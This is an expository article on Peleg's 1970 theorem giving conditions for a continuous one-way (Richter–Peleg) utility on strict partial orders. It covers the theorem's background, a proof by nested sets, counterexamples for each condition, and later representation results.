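# Peleg's theorem on continuous utility for strict partial orders

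## Utility functions and incomplete preferences before 1970

Peleg's theorem is a result in mathematical economics about preferences that leave some options unranked. Bezalel Peleg's *Utility Functions for Partially Ordered Topological Spaces* (1970) gave conditions under which such a preference has a continuous utility function. This function assigns every option a number, without sudden jumps, and gives the preferred option of any ranked pair the higher number. Economists already knew how to assign numbers to preferences that rank everything. Incomplete preferences are harder to represent because any two numbers can be compared, so a single function cannot record which options the agent left unranked. The question of whether a rational agent must be able to rank everything now also comes up in arguments about the design of AI agents.

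### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Let X be a set of options, such as jobs, meals or budgets, and let x ≿ y mean that an agent finds x at least as good as y. If x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y. If neither holds, the two options are incomparable. The relation ≿ is complete if no two options are incomparable, and transitive if x ≿ z whenever x ≿ y and y ≿ z. A preorder is a transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. Its strict part ≻ is a strict partial order, meaning that it is transitive and never ranks an option above itself.

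Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, describes someone who thinks $1,000 is about the best allocation in a funding decision and likes other sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers $955 to $950, but may have no sure preference between $1,080 and either of those sums. $1,080 cannot be exactly as good as both, because the person prefers one to the other. Fishburn uses "indifferent" for every pair without a strict preference, so indifference in his sense is not transitive. Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, use the word only for exact ties and call the other unranked pairs incomparable, so indifference in a preorder is always transitive in their sense.

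A utility function in the ordinary, two-way sense is a real-valued function u with x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Such a function can exist only for a complete preference, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Starting from strict preference alone, and requiring that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y), does not avoid the problem, because unranked options would then have equal utility. The agent ranks neither $950 nor $955 against $1,080, so all three would have the same utility, although the agent prefers $955 to $950.

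The remedy is to keep only one direction of the equivalence. A Richter–Peleg utility, named after Peleg and the economist Marcel Richter, is a function u with u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, and u(x) = u(y) whenever x ∼ y. The definition places no condition on the values of incomparable options, so u(x) > u(y) implies only that the agent does not find y at least as good as x. Gorno and Monteiro point out that equal values are also ambiguous, since the options may be indifferent or incomparable.

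One-way utilities are still useful for choosing. If x has the highest utility among the available options, the agent strictly prefers none of the others to x, since any option strictly preferred to x would have a higher utility. Such an x is called a maximal option.

### Finite and countable sets

Let A+ be the $955, A the $950 and B the $1,080. Then A+ ≻ A, and B is incomparable to both. Listing the options from the bottom up gives a one-way utility. Each step adds an option that is not strictly better than any other unlisted option. A finite set always has such an option, because transitivity prevents a sequence of ever-worse options from returning to an earlier one, so the sequence must end. If x ≻ y, x cannot be added while y is unlisted, so y comes earlier. Positions in the list therefore serve as utilities.

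The example allows three such lists, because B can go at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. Other utility functions give B the same number as one of the other two options.

| One-way utility | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B listed at the bottom | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B listed in the middle | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B listed at the top | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B level with A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B level with A+ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

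All five preserve the agent's only strict preference, but they have no other ranking in common. Someone who saw only the third row might wrongly infer that the agent likes B best.

In 1930 the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every strict partial order, on a set of any size, can be extended to a complete ranking. Fishburn gives the proof. If x and y are unranked, we can put y above x. By transitivity, y and everything above it must then rank above x and everything below it. The enlarged relation is still a strict partial order. Zorn's lemma, a standard axiom of set theory, supplies an extension that cannot be enlarged. This extension must rank every pair of distinct options, because an unranked pair could be used to enlarge it again.

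If the options are countable, meaning one can number them x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, such a ranking always has a utility function. Fishburn assigns values one option at a time. An option that ranks above all earlier ones gets a new highest number, one that ranks below them all gets a new lowest number, and one in between gets a rational number in the corresponding gap.

A different construction works without a complete ranking. Let L(x), the lower set of x, contain all options strictly worse than x. Give the option xₙ the weight 1/2ⁿ, and let u(x) be the total weight of L(x). If x ≻ y, then by transitivity everything worse than y is also worse than x, and y itself is in L(x) but not in L(y), so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least the weight of y. Options that the agent finds exactly equal have the same lower set, so they get the same number.

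Neither construction carries over directly to an uncountable set, such as the points of a line, because no sequence can list every option and uncountably many positive weights have an infinite sum.

### Uncountable sets and continuity

Some preferences on uncountable sets cannot be represented by any utility function. The standard example is the lexicographic order on the unit square, the set of pairs (x₁, x₂) of numbers between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the pair with the larger first coordinate and uses the second coordinate only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

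Gorno and Monteiro give a short proof that this order has no utility, even a one-way one. Suppose u were such a function. For each number t between 0 and 1, the agent prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so the open interval from u(t, 0) to u(t, 1) is non-empty. If s is larger than t, the agent prefers (s, 0) to (t, 1), so the interval for s lies above the interval for t. The intervals are therefore disjoint, and each contains a rational number that no other contains. This is a contradiction, because there are uncountably many values of t but only countably many rationals.

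The lexicographic order is complete, so its lack of a utility function is not due to incompleteness. Removing comparisons can even make a one-way utility possible. If the agent compares only pairs with the same first coordinate, the function u(x₁, x₂) = x₂ is a one-way utility, since the intervals for different first coordinates may now overlap. The failure can also occur in one dimension. Fishburn orders the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and places each positive number immediately above its negative, so each such pair again needs its own interval.

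In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu found that a complete preorder has a two-way utility exactly when there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≿ z ≿ y. The lexicographic square has no such set. Any option between (t, 0) and (t, 1) lies on the vertical line at t, so Z would need a point on each of uncountably many lines.

Economists want a utility function not only to exist but also to be continuous, partly because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set in ordinary space always reaches a maximum, and a maximum of a one-way utility is a maximal option. Continuity requires a notion of nearness among options. Mathematicians supply this with a topology, which specifies which sets of options are open. Informally, a set is open if each of its members has some room around it inside the set, as in the interval of numbers strictly between 0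 and 1. The closure of a set consists of the set and all points it comes arbitrarily near, so the closure of that interval includes 0 and 1. A function u is continuous if, for every option x, options sufficiently near x have values as near to u(x) as one likes; formally, for every open interval of numbers, the options with values in that interval form an open set.

If a complete preference has a continuous two-way utility u, the options worse than x are those with values below u(x), and they form an open set. So do the options better than x. In *Ordered Topological Spaces* (1941), the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg proved a converse for spaces that are connected, meaning they do not split into two separate open pieces, and separable, meaning some countable set of points has the whole space as its closure. On such a space, every complete and transitive preference whose better and worse sets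 are all open has a continuous utility. (Peleg used "separability" for a different condition, on the preference itself.) Debreu reached the same conclusion without connectedness, assuming instead that the topology has a countable base, which is a countable family of open sets whose unions give every open set. Every subset of ordinary finite-dimensional space has a countable base.

Debreu's proof removes unnecessary jumps from a utility that already exists. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 2, the agent prefers larger ones, and u(x) equals x below 1 and x + 1 from 1 upwards. The values skip from just under 1 to 2, although nothing in the preference corresponds to the jump. Sliding the upper part down by 1 closes the gap. Debreu's gap theorem (1964) guarantees that one can rescale any set of values, keeping their order, so that every remaining gap has a value in use at both ends.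 Varma's *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (1989) later replaced this step with an argument that uses only the order of the real numbers.

Completing an incomplete preference by Szpilrajn's method and then applying Debreu's theorem does not work in general, because Szpilrajn's method does not use the topology. It may rank one option just below another and scatter the options close to the first throughout the ranking, so the better and worse sets of the completed preference need not be open.

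Open lower sets are also not necessary for a continuous one-way utility when preferences are incomplete. Suppose that, among the numbers from 0 to 1, an agent prefers 1 to 0 and makes no other comparison. The lower set of 1 contains only 0 and is not open, yet u(x) = x is a continuous one-way utility. A theorem for incomplete preferences therefore needed different assumptions.

### Aumann's lotteries and the question that remained

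The first systematic utility theory without completeness dealt with lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms ranks them by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Completeness was one of the axioms, though they thought it "very dubious" whether that idealization was appropriate.

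In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms. He granted that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons concern hypothetical situations that will never arise, and some are too complex for intuition to settle. A person may also have rough preferences without precise ones. Aumann's example is someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefers the lottery when those chances are swapped, and declines to name the break-even point. Aumann asked whether it is "rational" to force decisions in such cases. The examples give good reason to think that a reasonable person can lack a preference, but they do not settle how that person should act when a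 choice is unavoidable, since picking the cocoa need not express a judgement that it is better.

Aumann kept the remaining axioms in a form suited to incomplete preferences. One is independence: x ≿ y holds exactly when it still holds after one mixes both lotteries, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Another is a weak Archimedean condition, which excludes infinitely large differences in value. If y mixed with any share of x, however small, is strictly better than z, then z is not strictly better than y. When there are finitely many basic prizes, these axioms guarantee a function u that satisfies the expected-utility formula

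u(px + (1 − p)y) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

and gives the higher number to the preferred lottery of any ranked pair.

The cocoa drinker's preferences show two ways in which this theory is weaker than the complete one. If u(coffee) = 0 and u(tea) = 1, the two lotteries have expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the stated preferences require only that u(cocoa) lie strictly between them. In the complete theory, fixing a zero and a unit makes utilities unique, but here it leaves an interval of possible values for cocoa. A higher utility also no longer implies a preference. If u(cocoa) = 0.6, cocoa has a higher utility than an even lottery between coffee and tea, but the drinker has expressed no preference between them.

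In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that Theorem B was false as stated and that Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem B holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or if one strengthens the Archimedean assumption. The restriction to finitely many prizes also mattered, because Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, constructed a preference on a space of countably infinite dimension that has no utility. Kannai also found necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various linear spaces.

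In *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966), Richter gave sufficient conditions for a one-way utility to agree with preferences inferred from people's choices. An economist who observes purchases learns only how people compare what they bought with what they could have bought instead.

Aumann did not have to treat continuity separately, because with finitely many prizes an expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities, and every such function is continuous. But many sets of options have no mixing operation, so this argument does not apply to them. Peleg asked which conditions on a strict partial order guarantee a continuous one-way utility when the options form a topological space with no other structure.

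## Peleg's 1970 theorem: statement, assumptions and proof

Peleg answered this question in a four-page article in *Econometrica*. He gave three conditions, one on the preference alone and two that connect it to the topology. Caterino, Ceppitelli and Maccarino (2009), in *Continuous utility functions on submetrizable hemicompact k-spaces*, credit Peleg with the first sufficient conditions for a continuous utility when the order on a topological space is only partial.

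### The statement

Let ≻ be a strict partial order on a topological space X, and let L(x) again be the set of all options strictly worse than x. Suppose that three conditions hold:

1. Openness: L(x) is an open set for every x.
2. Separability: there is a countable set D of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≻ d ≻ y.
3. Spaciousness: whenever x ≻ y, the closure of L(y) lies inside L(x).

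Then there is a continuous real-valued function u on X with u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y.

Openness means that an agent who strictly prefers x to y also strictly prefers x to everything sufficiently near y. Separability means that some countable set of options contains one strictly between x and y whenever x ≻ y. Transitivity already implies that L(x) contains L(y) whenever x ≻ y. Spaciousness adds that x must also be strictly better than every option on the boundary of L(y).

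Minguzzi (2026), in *Spacetimes as Continuous Posets*, applies the theorem with these same hypotheses and a continuous u. Minguzzi (2009), in *Time functions as utilities*, omits the word "continuous" when stating the theorem, although the paper later uses it to obtain continuous functions. The omission matters because separability alone is enough for a one-way utility that may be discontinuous.

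Reversing the preference and changing the sign of the utility gives a mirror image of the theorem. In this version, the set of options better than x must be open for every x, and its closure must lie inside the set of options better than y whenever x ≻ y.

### An example with two criteria

Suppose jobs differ only in pay and free time, both measured relative to the agent's present job, so each job is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The agent strictly prefers one job to another exactly when the first offers more of both.

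All three conditions hold. L(x) is open because it is the region below and to the left of x, without its edges. D can be the set of points with rational coordinates, since there is a rational number strictly between any two different numbers. The closure of L(y) adds the edges, so it consists of all z with z₁ ≤ y₁ and z₂ ≤ y₂. If x ≻ y, every such z has z₁ ≤ y₁ < x₁ and z₂ ≤ y₂ < x₂, so z is in L(x).

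The function u(x) = x₁ + x₂ is a continuous one-way utility. It gives the job (3, 0) the value 3 and the job (1, 1) the value 2, but the agent does not prefer the first job, which has more pay but less free time. The function x₁ + 3x₂ is an equally valid one-way utility and ranks the two jobs in the opposite order, with values 3 and 4.

Separability is not always so easy to check directly. It follows from three other conditions:

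- Some countable set C of options has the whole space as its closure.
- For every option, the set of better options and the set of worse options are both open.
- Every option that has something worse than it lies in the closure of its own lower set, so that strictly worse options come arbitrarily near it.

To see why, suppose x ≻ y. The options better than y form an open set around x, and L(x) comes arbitrarily near x, so the two sets overlap. The overlap is open and non-empty, so it contains a member of C, which lies strictly between x and y.

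### A proof by nested sets

One can prove the theorem by adapting Urysohn's lemma, a standard result in topology. The lemma builds a continuous function from nested open sets, one for each of a dense set of fractions between 0 and 1. The function's value at a point is the fraction at which the growing sets begin to contain that point. Mehta (1986) proved a closely related theorem this way in *Existence of an Order-Preserving Function on Normally Preordered Spaces*, using Leopoldo Nachbin's version of the lemma for ordered spaces. Under Peleg's conditions, the lower sets can serve as the nested sets.

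Let d₁ and d₂ be members of D with d₂ ≻ d₁, and write z(0) for d₁ and z(1) for d₂. By separability, D has a member z(1/2) strictly between them. It also has a member z(1/4) strictly between z(0) and z(1/2), and a member z(3/4) strictly between z(1/2) and z(1). Continuing in this way, we get a member z(r) of D for every dyadic fraction r from 0 to 1, that is, every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. By construction, z(s) ≻ z(r) whenever s > r.

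Let f(x) be the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the fractions r for which x is in L(z(r)), or 1 if there are no such fractions. In the job example, with d₁ = (0, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1), we can choose z(r) = (r, r). A job is worse than (r, r) exactly when both of its coordinates are below r, so f(x) is the larger of the two coordinates, but never below 0 or above 1.

The function f never reverses a preference. If x ≻ y and x is in L(z(r)), then z(r) ≻ x ≻ y, so y is in L(z(r)) too. Every fraction r used to define f(x) is therefore also used to define f(y), so f(y) ≤ f(x).

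The function f is continuous if, for every number a, the options with f(x) < a form an open set and so do the options with f(x) > a. This needs proof only for a from 0 to 1. The options with f(x) < a are those in L(z(r)) for some r < a, so they form a union of open sets, which is open.

The other half uses spaciousness. If f(x) > a, choose dyadic fractions r < s strictly between a and f(x). Then x is not in L(z(s)). Since z(s) ≻ z(r), the closure of L(z(r)) lies inside L(z(s)), so x is outside that closure. Some open set around x therefore contains no point of L(z(r)) or of the smaller sets L(z(q)) with q < r, so f ≥ r > a throughout that open set.

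So far f separates only some pairs. In the job example it gives (2, 2) and (3, 3) the same value, 1, although the agent prefers (3, 3). But f does separate x and y whenever x ≻ d₂ ≻ d₁ ≻ y. In that case y is in L(z(0)), so f(y) = 0. If x were in some L(z(r)), we would have z(r) ≻ x ≻ d₂, but z(r) is either d₂ or worse than d₂. So x is in none of these sets, and f(x) = 1.

Every ranked pair has this form for some choice of d₁ and d₂. Given x ≻ y, separability supplies d₂ with x ≻ d₂ ≻ y, and a second application supplies d₁ with d₂ ≻ d₁ ≻ y. Because D is countable, there are only countably many pairs (d₁, d₂). Number their functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and let

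u(x) = f₁(x)/2 + f₂(x)/4 + f₃(x)/8 + …

For every n, the terms after the nth add up to at most 1/2ⁿ, so u is everywhere within 1/2ⁿ of a continuous function. Hence u is continuous. If x ≻ y, every function is at least as large at x as at y, and at least one equals 1 at x and 0 at y. Therefore u(x) > u(y).

If the strict preference comes from a preorder, u also gives equal values to options that are exactly tied, as the definition of a Richter–Peleg utility requires. When x ∼ y, the same options are strictly better than x and y, so x and y belong to the same lower sets and every fₙ gives them the same value. The size of a difference in u has no meaning because it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the pairs. A different numbering can also change the order u gives two incomparable options.

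### What each condition contributes

A variant of the weighted sum for countable sets constructs a utility function from transitivity and separability, without using the topology. Let d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on be the members of D, and define the value of x as minus the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every dₙ strictly better than x. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity every dₙ better than x is also better than y, so the value of x is at least that of y. Separability supplies a dₙ that is better than y but not better than x, so the value of x is strictly higher.

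If we add openness, the same function becomes upper semicontinuous: options sufficiently near x have values at most slightly above that of x, though possibly far below it. This is because any dₙ better than x is also better than everything near x, so nearby options lose the same amount for that dₙ. Andrikopoulos (2020), in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, notes that Peleg obtained semicontinuous utilities as well as continuous ones. An upper semicontinuous function still reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set in ordinary space. Spaciousness, which rules out the remaining downward jumps, is therefore unnecessary for someone who wants a utility only to find a maximal option in such a set.

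Dropping any one of the three conditions makes the theorem false, as the first three examples in the table show. The last three show that a preference can violate each of them and still have a continuous one-way utility.

| Options and strict preference | Open sets | Open lower sets | Separable | Spacious | Continuous one-way utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers between 0 and 1, larger is better | Only the intervals (0, a), the empty set and the whole space | Yes | Yes | No | None |
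| Numbers between 0 and 1, larger is better | Only the intervals (a, 1), the empty set and the whole space | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Lexicographic unit square | Every set | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Plane, at least as large in both coordinates and larger in one | The usual ones | No | No | Yes | x₁ + x₂ |
| Events in a plane with a barrier | The usual ones | Yes | Yes | No | Time |
| Finitely many options, some of them ranked | Every set | Yes | No | Yes | Position in a list |

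In the first example, the lower set of x is the interval (0, x), which is open, and the rational numbers make the order separable. But the closure of every lower set is the whole space, so spaciousness fails. Every continuous real-valued function on this space is constant. If one took two different values, continuity would give two disjoint non-empty open sets, but any two intervals (0, a) and (0, b) overlap. The function u(x) = x is still upper semicontinuous.

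The second example reverses the open sets. The closure of (0, y) is now (0, y], which lies inside (0, x) whenever x is larger than y, so the order is spacious, but the lower sets are no longer open. Any two non-empty open sets still overlap, so the continuous functions are again constant.

In the discrete topology, every set is both open and closed, so openness holds trivially and spaciousness reduces to transitivity. The lexicographic square with this topology therefore violates only separability, and it has no one-way utility, continuous or not.

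The fourth example changes the job example slightly so that the agent also prefers a job with more pay and the same free time. The lower set of x now includes jobs directly below it and directly to its left. These jobs have neighbours that are not worse than x, so the lower set is not open. Separability fails because, as in the lexicographic square, D would need a point on every vertical line. The function x₁ + x₂ is still a continuous one-way utility, but Peleg's theorem does not establish this. That is a serious limitation for economics, where "more of one good and no less of any other" is a standard reason for a preference.

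For the fifth example, let an option be an event with a position and a time, and let x ≻ y mean that something moving more slowly than speed 1 can get from y to x. Remove from the plane all events at time 0 with position 0 or less, which act as a momentary barrier. Let y be the event at position 1 and time 1, and z the event at position −1 and time −1. A traveller who starts slightly to the right of z can just pass the end of the barrier and reach y, so z is in the closure of L(y). A traveller who starts at z would have to cover more than one unit of distance in one unit of time to pass the barrier, so they cannot reach any event after time 0. Hence z is not in L(x) for any x ≻ y, and spaciousness fails. Time is still a continuous function that increases along every journey.

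This example also shows where spaciousness requires more than continuity does. If u is a continuous one-way utility and z is in the closure of L(y), then u(z) ≤ u(y). So if x ≻ y, then u(z) < u(x), and the agent cannot strictly prefer z to x. Spaciousness also requires the agent to strictly prefer x to z, but a continuous utility can exist when x and z are incomparable.

The order in the example comes from relativity theory, where the speed limit is the speed of light. Minguzzi observed in 2009 that this order satisfies openness and separability in every spacetime in which no event precedes itself, and proved that spaciousness is equivalent to a known condition called future reflectivity. Peleg's theorem then implied that every such spacetime that is future or past reflective has a continuous function that increases along all slower-than-light journeys, which was a new result in physics.

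Finite orders are a simpler exception, because none with a strict preference can satisfy separability. If x ≻ y, separability requires an option strictly between them, then another strictly between that option and y, and so on without end. Peleg's theorem therefore does not cover even the three funding sums $950, $955 and $1,080, for which a simple list gave a utility.

### Complete preferences and Debreu's theorem

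Spaciousness holds automatically for a complete preference whose better and worse sets are all open. Suppose x ≻ y. The set of options better than y is open, so the set of options not better than y is closed. This closed set contains L(y), so it also contains the closure of L(y). By completeness, every option in it is either worse than y or exactly as good as y, so x is strictly better than all of them. When preferences are incomplete, the last step can fail because an option that is not better than y may be incomparable to both y and x, as the event z is in the barrier example.

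A one-way utility for a complete preference is also a two-way utility if it gives exact ties equal values. If u(x) > u(y), then y is neither better than x nor exactly as good, so x ≻ y by completeness. For a complete preference with open better and worse sets, separability is therefore the only one of Peleg's conditions left to check. If it holds, the theorem gives a continuous utility in the ordinary sense.

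Separability also holds on the connected spaces of Eilenberg's theorem. Suppose x ≻ y. By completeness, every option is worse than x or better than y. If no option were both, the space would split into two disjoint non-empty open sets, which connectedness rules out. The options strictly between x and y therefore form a non-empty open set, which must contain a member of any countable set whose closure is the whole space.

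Debreu's theorem needs an extra step, because it assumes a countable base instead of connectedness and so allows jumps. In the paper on normally preordered spaces, Mehta shows how to remove them. For each jump x ≻ y, some set in the countable base contains y and lies inside L(x). If exactly tied options count as one, different jumps require different sets, so there are only countably many jumps. Inserting a copy of an open interval of real numbers into each jump gives an enlarged space with no jumps. The members of a countable dense set, together with the rational points of the inserted intervals, make its order separable. A continuous utility on the enlarged space is also a continuous utility on the original options. Mehta used this construction with the Nachbin-type theorem, but the enlarged space also satisfies Peleg's conditions.

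Lee (1972), in *The Theorems of Debreu and Peleg for Ordered Topological Spaces*, discussed Debreu's and Peleg's theorems together in a three-page note. Mehta's *Ordered topological spaces and the theorems of Debreu and Peleg* (1983) proved that Peleg's theorem generalizes Debreu's. Mehta's *On a theorem of Peleg* (1984) reached the same conclusion through a result that Fleischer had published in 1961. Fleischer showed that a complete order without ties matches the order of some set of real numbers if it has only countably many jumps and its order topology has a countable dense set. Peleg's theorem implies Fleischer's, which in turn implies Debreu's.

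Peleg's theorem also covers some complete preferences that Eilenberg's and Debreu's theorems do not. One of Mehta's examples is the real line with its usual order and a topology in which every set is open. This space is not connected and has no countable base, but the rational numbers make the order separable, and the other two conditions hold trivially. Mehta also generalized Fleischer's theorem to incomplete preferences, but *On a Theorem of Fleischer* (Mehta 1986) left open exactly how that generalization relates to Peleg's theorem.

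## Later results on representing incomplete preferences, 1971 to 2026

Peleg's conditions guarantee a continuous one-way utility, but many preferences that don't satisfy them also have one. A single such function keeps only part of the preference. Some later authors looked for better conditions for a single function, and others used several functions at once to recover the whole preference.

In *A Note on Representing Partial Orderings* (1976), Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen discussed what is lost when a single function represents a partial ordering. According to Gorno and Monteiro, they called such a function a "transparent quasi-representation", because it respects every strict preference but leaves the meaning of equal values ambiguous. For example, a utility that gives $950 and $1,080 the value 1 and $955 the value 2 fits the person in Fishburn's example, but it also fits someone who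 finds $950 and $1,080 exactly equal and therefore prefers $955 to both. When all three sums are available, $1,080 is a maximal option for Fishburn's person but not for the other.

### Better conditions for a single function

In 1983 V. L. Levin replaced Peleg's requirement of open lower sets with the requirement that weak preference be a closed preorder. A preorder ≿ is closed if x ≿ y whenever xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and xₙ ≿ yₙ for every n. Levin's theorem, in the form that Minguzzi gives, is that every closed preorder on a locally compact Hausdorff space with a countable base has a continuous Richter–Peleg utility. These spaces include every closed subset of finite-dimensional Euclidean space and every countable set with the discrete topology.

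The theorem covers two important cases that Peleg's does not. One is an agent who prefers a job with more pay and no less free time, since the inequalities x₁ ≥ y₁ for pay and x₂ ≥ y₂ for free time still hold in the limit. The other is any preorder on finitely many options. The lexicographic order on the unit square, by contrast, is not closed, because an agent with this order prefers (½ + 1/n, 0) to (½, 1) for every n ≥ 2, but the limit (½, 0) is worse than (½, 1).

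Peleg's theorem also covers cases that Levin's does not cover directly. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another exactly when it offers strictly more of both pay and free time. The agent prefers (1, 1/n) to (0, 0) for every n, but does not rank the limit (1, 0) against (0, 0), so this preference is not closed. In this example, one can still apply Levin's theorem to the larger, closed preorder "at least as much of both". Any utility for that preorder also respects the agent's strict preferences, since they are all strict preferences of the preorder too.

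Levin's conditions are still only sufficient. Gerhard Herden's *On the Existence of Utility Functions* (1989) gives conditions that are also necessary. A set of options is increasing if it contains everything at least as good as any of its members. In Gorno and Monteiro's equivalent form, Herden's result is that a preorder has a Richter–Peleg utility exactly when there are countably many increasing sets B₁, B₂, … such that, whenever x ≻ y, some Bₙ contains x but not y.

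Given a utility u, the sets of options x with u(x) > q, one for each rational q, form such a list. Conversely, given the list, adding 1/2ⁿ for every Bₙ that contains x gives a utility, by the same argument as for the earlier weighted sums.

Herden studied continuous utilities using nested families of open sets like those in the proof of Peleg's theorem. Each set in a family contains everything that is no better than one of its members. Whenever the closure of one set lies inside another, the family has a third set that fits between them in the same way. As Bosi and Zuanon explain in *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*, a preorder has a continuous Richter–Peleg utility exactly when there are countably many such families and, whenever x ≻ y, at least one family has y in all of its sets and x in none.

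Under Peleg's conditions, the lower sets L(x) provide these families, but Herden's theorem allows any suitable open sets. For the agent who likes more of either good, the lower sets are not open, but the open half-planes x₁ + x₂ < r can be used instead. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because the obvious way to find the families is to start from a utility function, which is what one is trying to find.

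A result by Herden and Pallack, which Bosi and Zuanon also report, is easier to apply. Suppose the space has a countable base and, for each pair x ≻ y, there is a continuous function f, possibly different for each pair, that never reverses a weak preference and has f(x) > f(y). Then a single such function works for all pairs. For each pair, some rational q lies between f(y) and f(x), and the pairs (s, t) with f(s) > q > f(t) form an open set containing (x, y). Because the space has a countable base, countably many of these open sets cover all the strict preferences. Rescaling the corresponding functions to take values between 0 and 1 and adding them with halving weights, as in the proof of Peleg's theorem, gives the required function.

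These results all assume a preorder. But an observer may have recorded only some of an agent's comparisons, and the record need not be transitive. If it contains a ≻ b and b ≻ c but no comparison of a and c, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c still respects the recorded preferences. Gorno and Monteiro asked when an arbitrary relation has a Richter–Peleg utility, and the August 2026 version of their paper gives a complete answer.

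Their first condition is strong acyclicity, which means that every preference in a cycle x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ ≿ x₁ is an indifference. The condition is necessary because utility cannot rise along such a cycle and must end where it began, so it is the same throughout.

In Fishburn's example, whether a Richter–Peleg utility exists depends on whether we treat unranked sums as indifferent or incomparable. If they are indifferent, then $955 ≻ $950 ∼ $1,080 ∼ $955 is a cycle containing a strict preference, so no such utility exists. Treating them as incomparable removes the cycle, and utilities are then easy to find. The theory therefore doesn't cover complete preferences with intransitive indifference, which economists use to model people who cannot notice small differences.

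On a countable set, strong acyclicity alone is enough for a utility to exist. One first adds every comparison that follows from the recorded ones by transitivity. Strong acyclicity ensures that adding these comparisons doesn't turn any strict preference into a tie, and the weighted sum of lower sets then gives a utility for the resulting preorder.

An uncountable set needs a further condition, which Gorno and Monteiro call separability. It differs from Peleg's condition of the same name. They group options into disjoint sets called strata, where no member of a stratum is strictly better than another member of the same stratum. If some member of a stratum A is strictly better than some member of a stratum A′, then no member of A′ is strictly better than any member of A. A stratum separates a pair x ≻ y if x is at least as good as some member of it and y is not strictly better than any member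 of it.

Suppose that a ≻ c and b ≻ c, while a and b are incomparable. The stratum {a} separates a from c but not b from c, because b is not at least as good as a. The stratum {a, b} separates both pairs. It functions like an indifference class, even though the agent is not indifferent between a and b.

A countable list of strata that separates every strict preference in a preorder yields a utility. For each n, x gets 1/2ⁿ if it is at least as good as some member of the nth stratum, and another 1/2ⁿ if it is strictly better than some member. The utility of x is the sum of these amounts. With the single stratum {a, b}, a and b each get ½ and c gets 0.

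Gorno and Monteiro show that the converse can fail without added options, by constructing an uncountable partial order that has a Richter–Peleg utility but no countable list of separating strata. Their condition therefore allows one to add imaginary options first, as long as the original comparisons stay the same. Given a utility u, they add a "shadow" of each option x at every rational level q below u(x), and rank the shadow below x. Shadows of different options at the same level are incomparable, so each level forms one stratum. If x ≻ y, there is a rational q between u(y) and u(x). Then x is better than its own shadow at level q, but y is not above any shadow at that level, because only options with utility greater than q have one and u(y) is below q.

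The full theorem is that a relation has a Richter–Peleg utility exactly when it is strongly acyclic and the preorder it generates satisfies the strata condition. For a complete preorder, the strata condition reduces to the existence of Debreu's countable set Z. For preorders in general, it is equivalent to Herden's condition, which is often easier to check because it requires no imaginary options. The newer theorem also covers intransitive relations and has a direct link to Debreu's result.

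The theorem also explains an impossibility in welfare economics. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra studied infinite streams of well-being, with one number between 0 and 1 for each generation. They proved in 2003 that no real-valued function on these streams both rises whenever some generation gains and none loses, and stays the same when finitely many generations trade places. Gorno and Monteiro show that such a function would be exactly a Richter–Peleg utility for a certain preorder, which must therefore violate the strata condition. Complete rankings with both properties exist, but no real-valued function can represent them.

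None of this guarantees continuity. Gorno and Monteiro leave open the general question of when the utility in their theorem can be continuous.

### Recovering the whole preference with several functions

A multi-utility representation is a set of functions such that x ≿ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. For the agent who wants more pay and more free time, the two coordinates x₁ and x₂ form such a set. The job (3, 0) has the higher x₁ and the job (1, 1) has the higher x₂, so the agent does not rank them. The agent is indifferent between two jobs exactly when every function gives them the same value.

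Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, treated the functions as the components of a vector-valued utility and proved continuous and semicontinuous representation theorems for preferences that are, in a certain sense, "not too incomplete". If the number and form of the functions are unrestricted, every preorder has a multi-utility representation. For each option z, let v_z(x) be 1 if x ≿ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, transitivity implies v_z(x) ≥ v_z(y) for every z. If x is not at least as good as y, then v_y(x) = 0 and v_y(y) = 1, so the inequality fails for z = y.

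The lexicographic square has a multi-utility representation, although it has no Richter–Peleg utility. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) studied when the functions in such a representation can be continuous or semicontinuous. They found the requirements "surprisingly weak" unless the set of functions must be finite.

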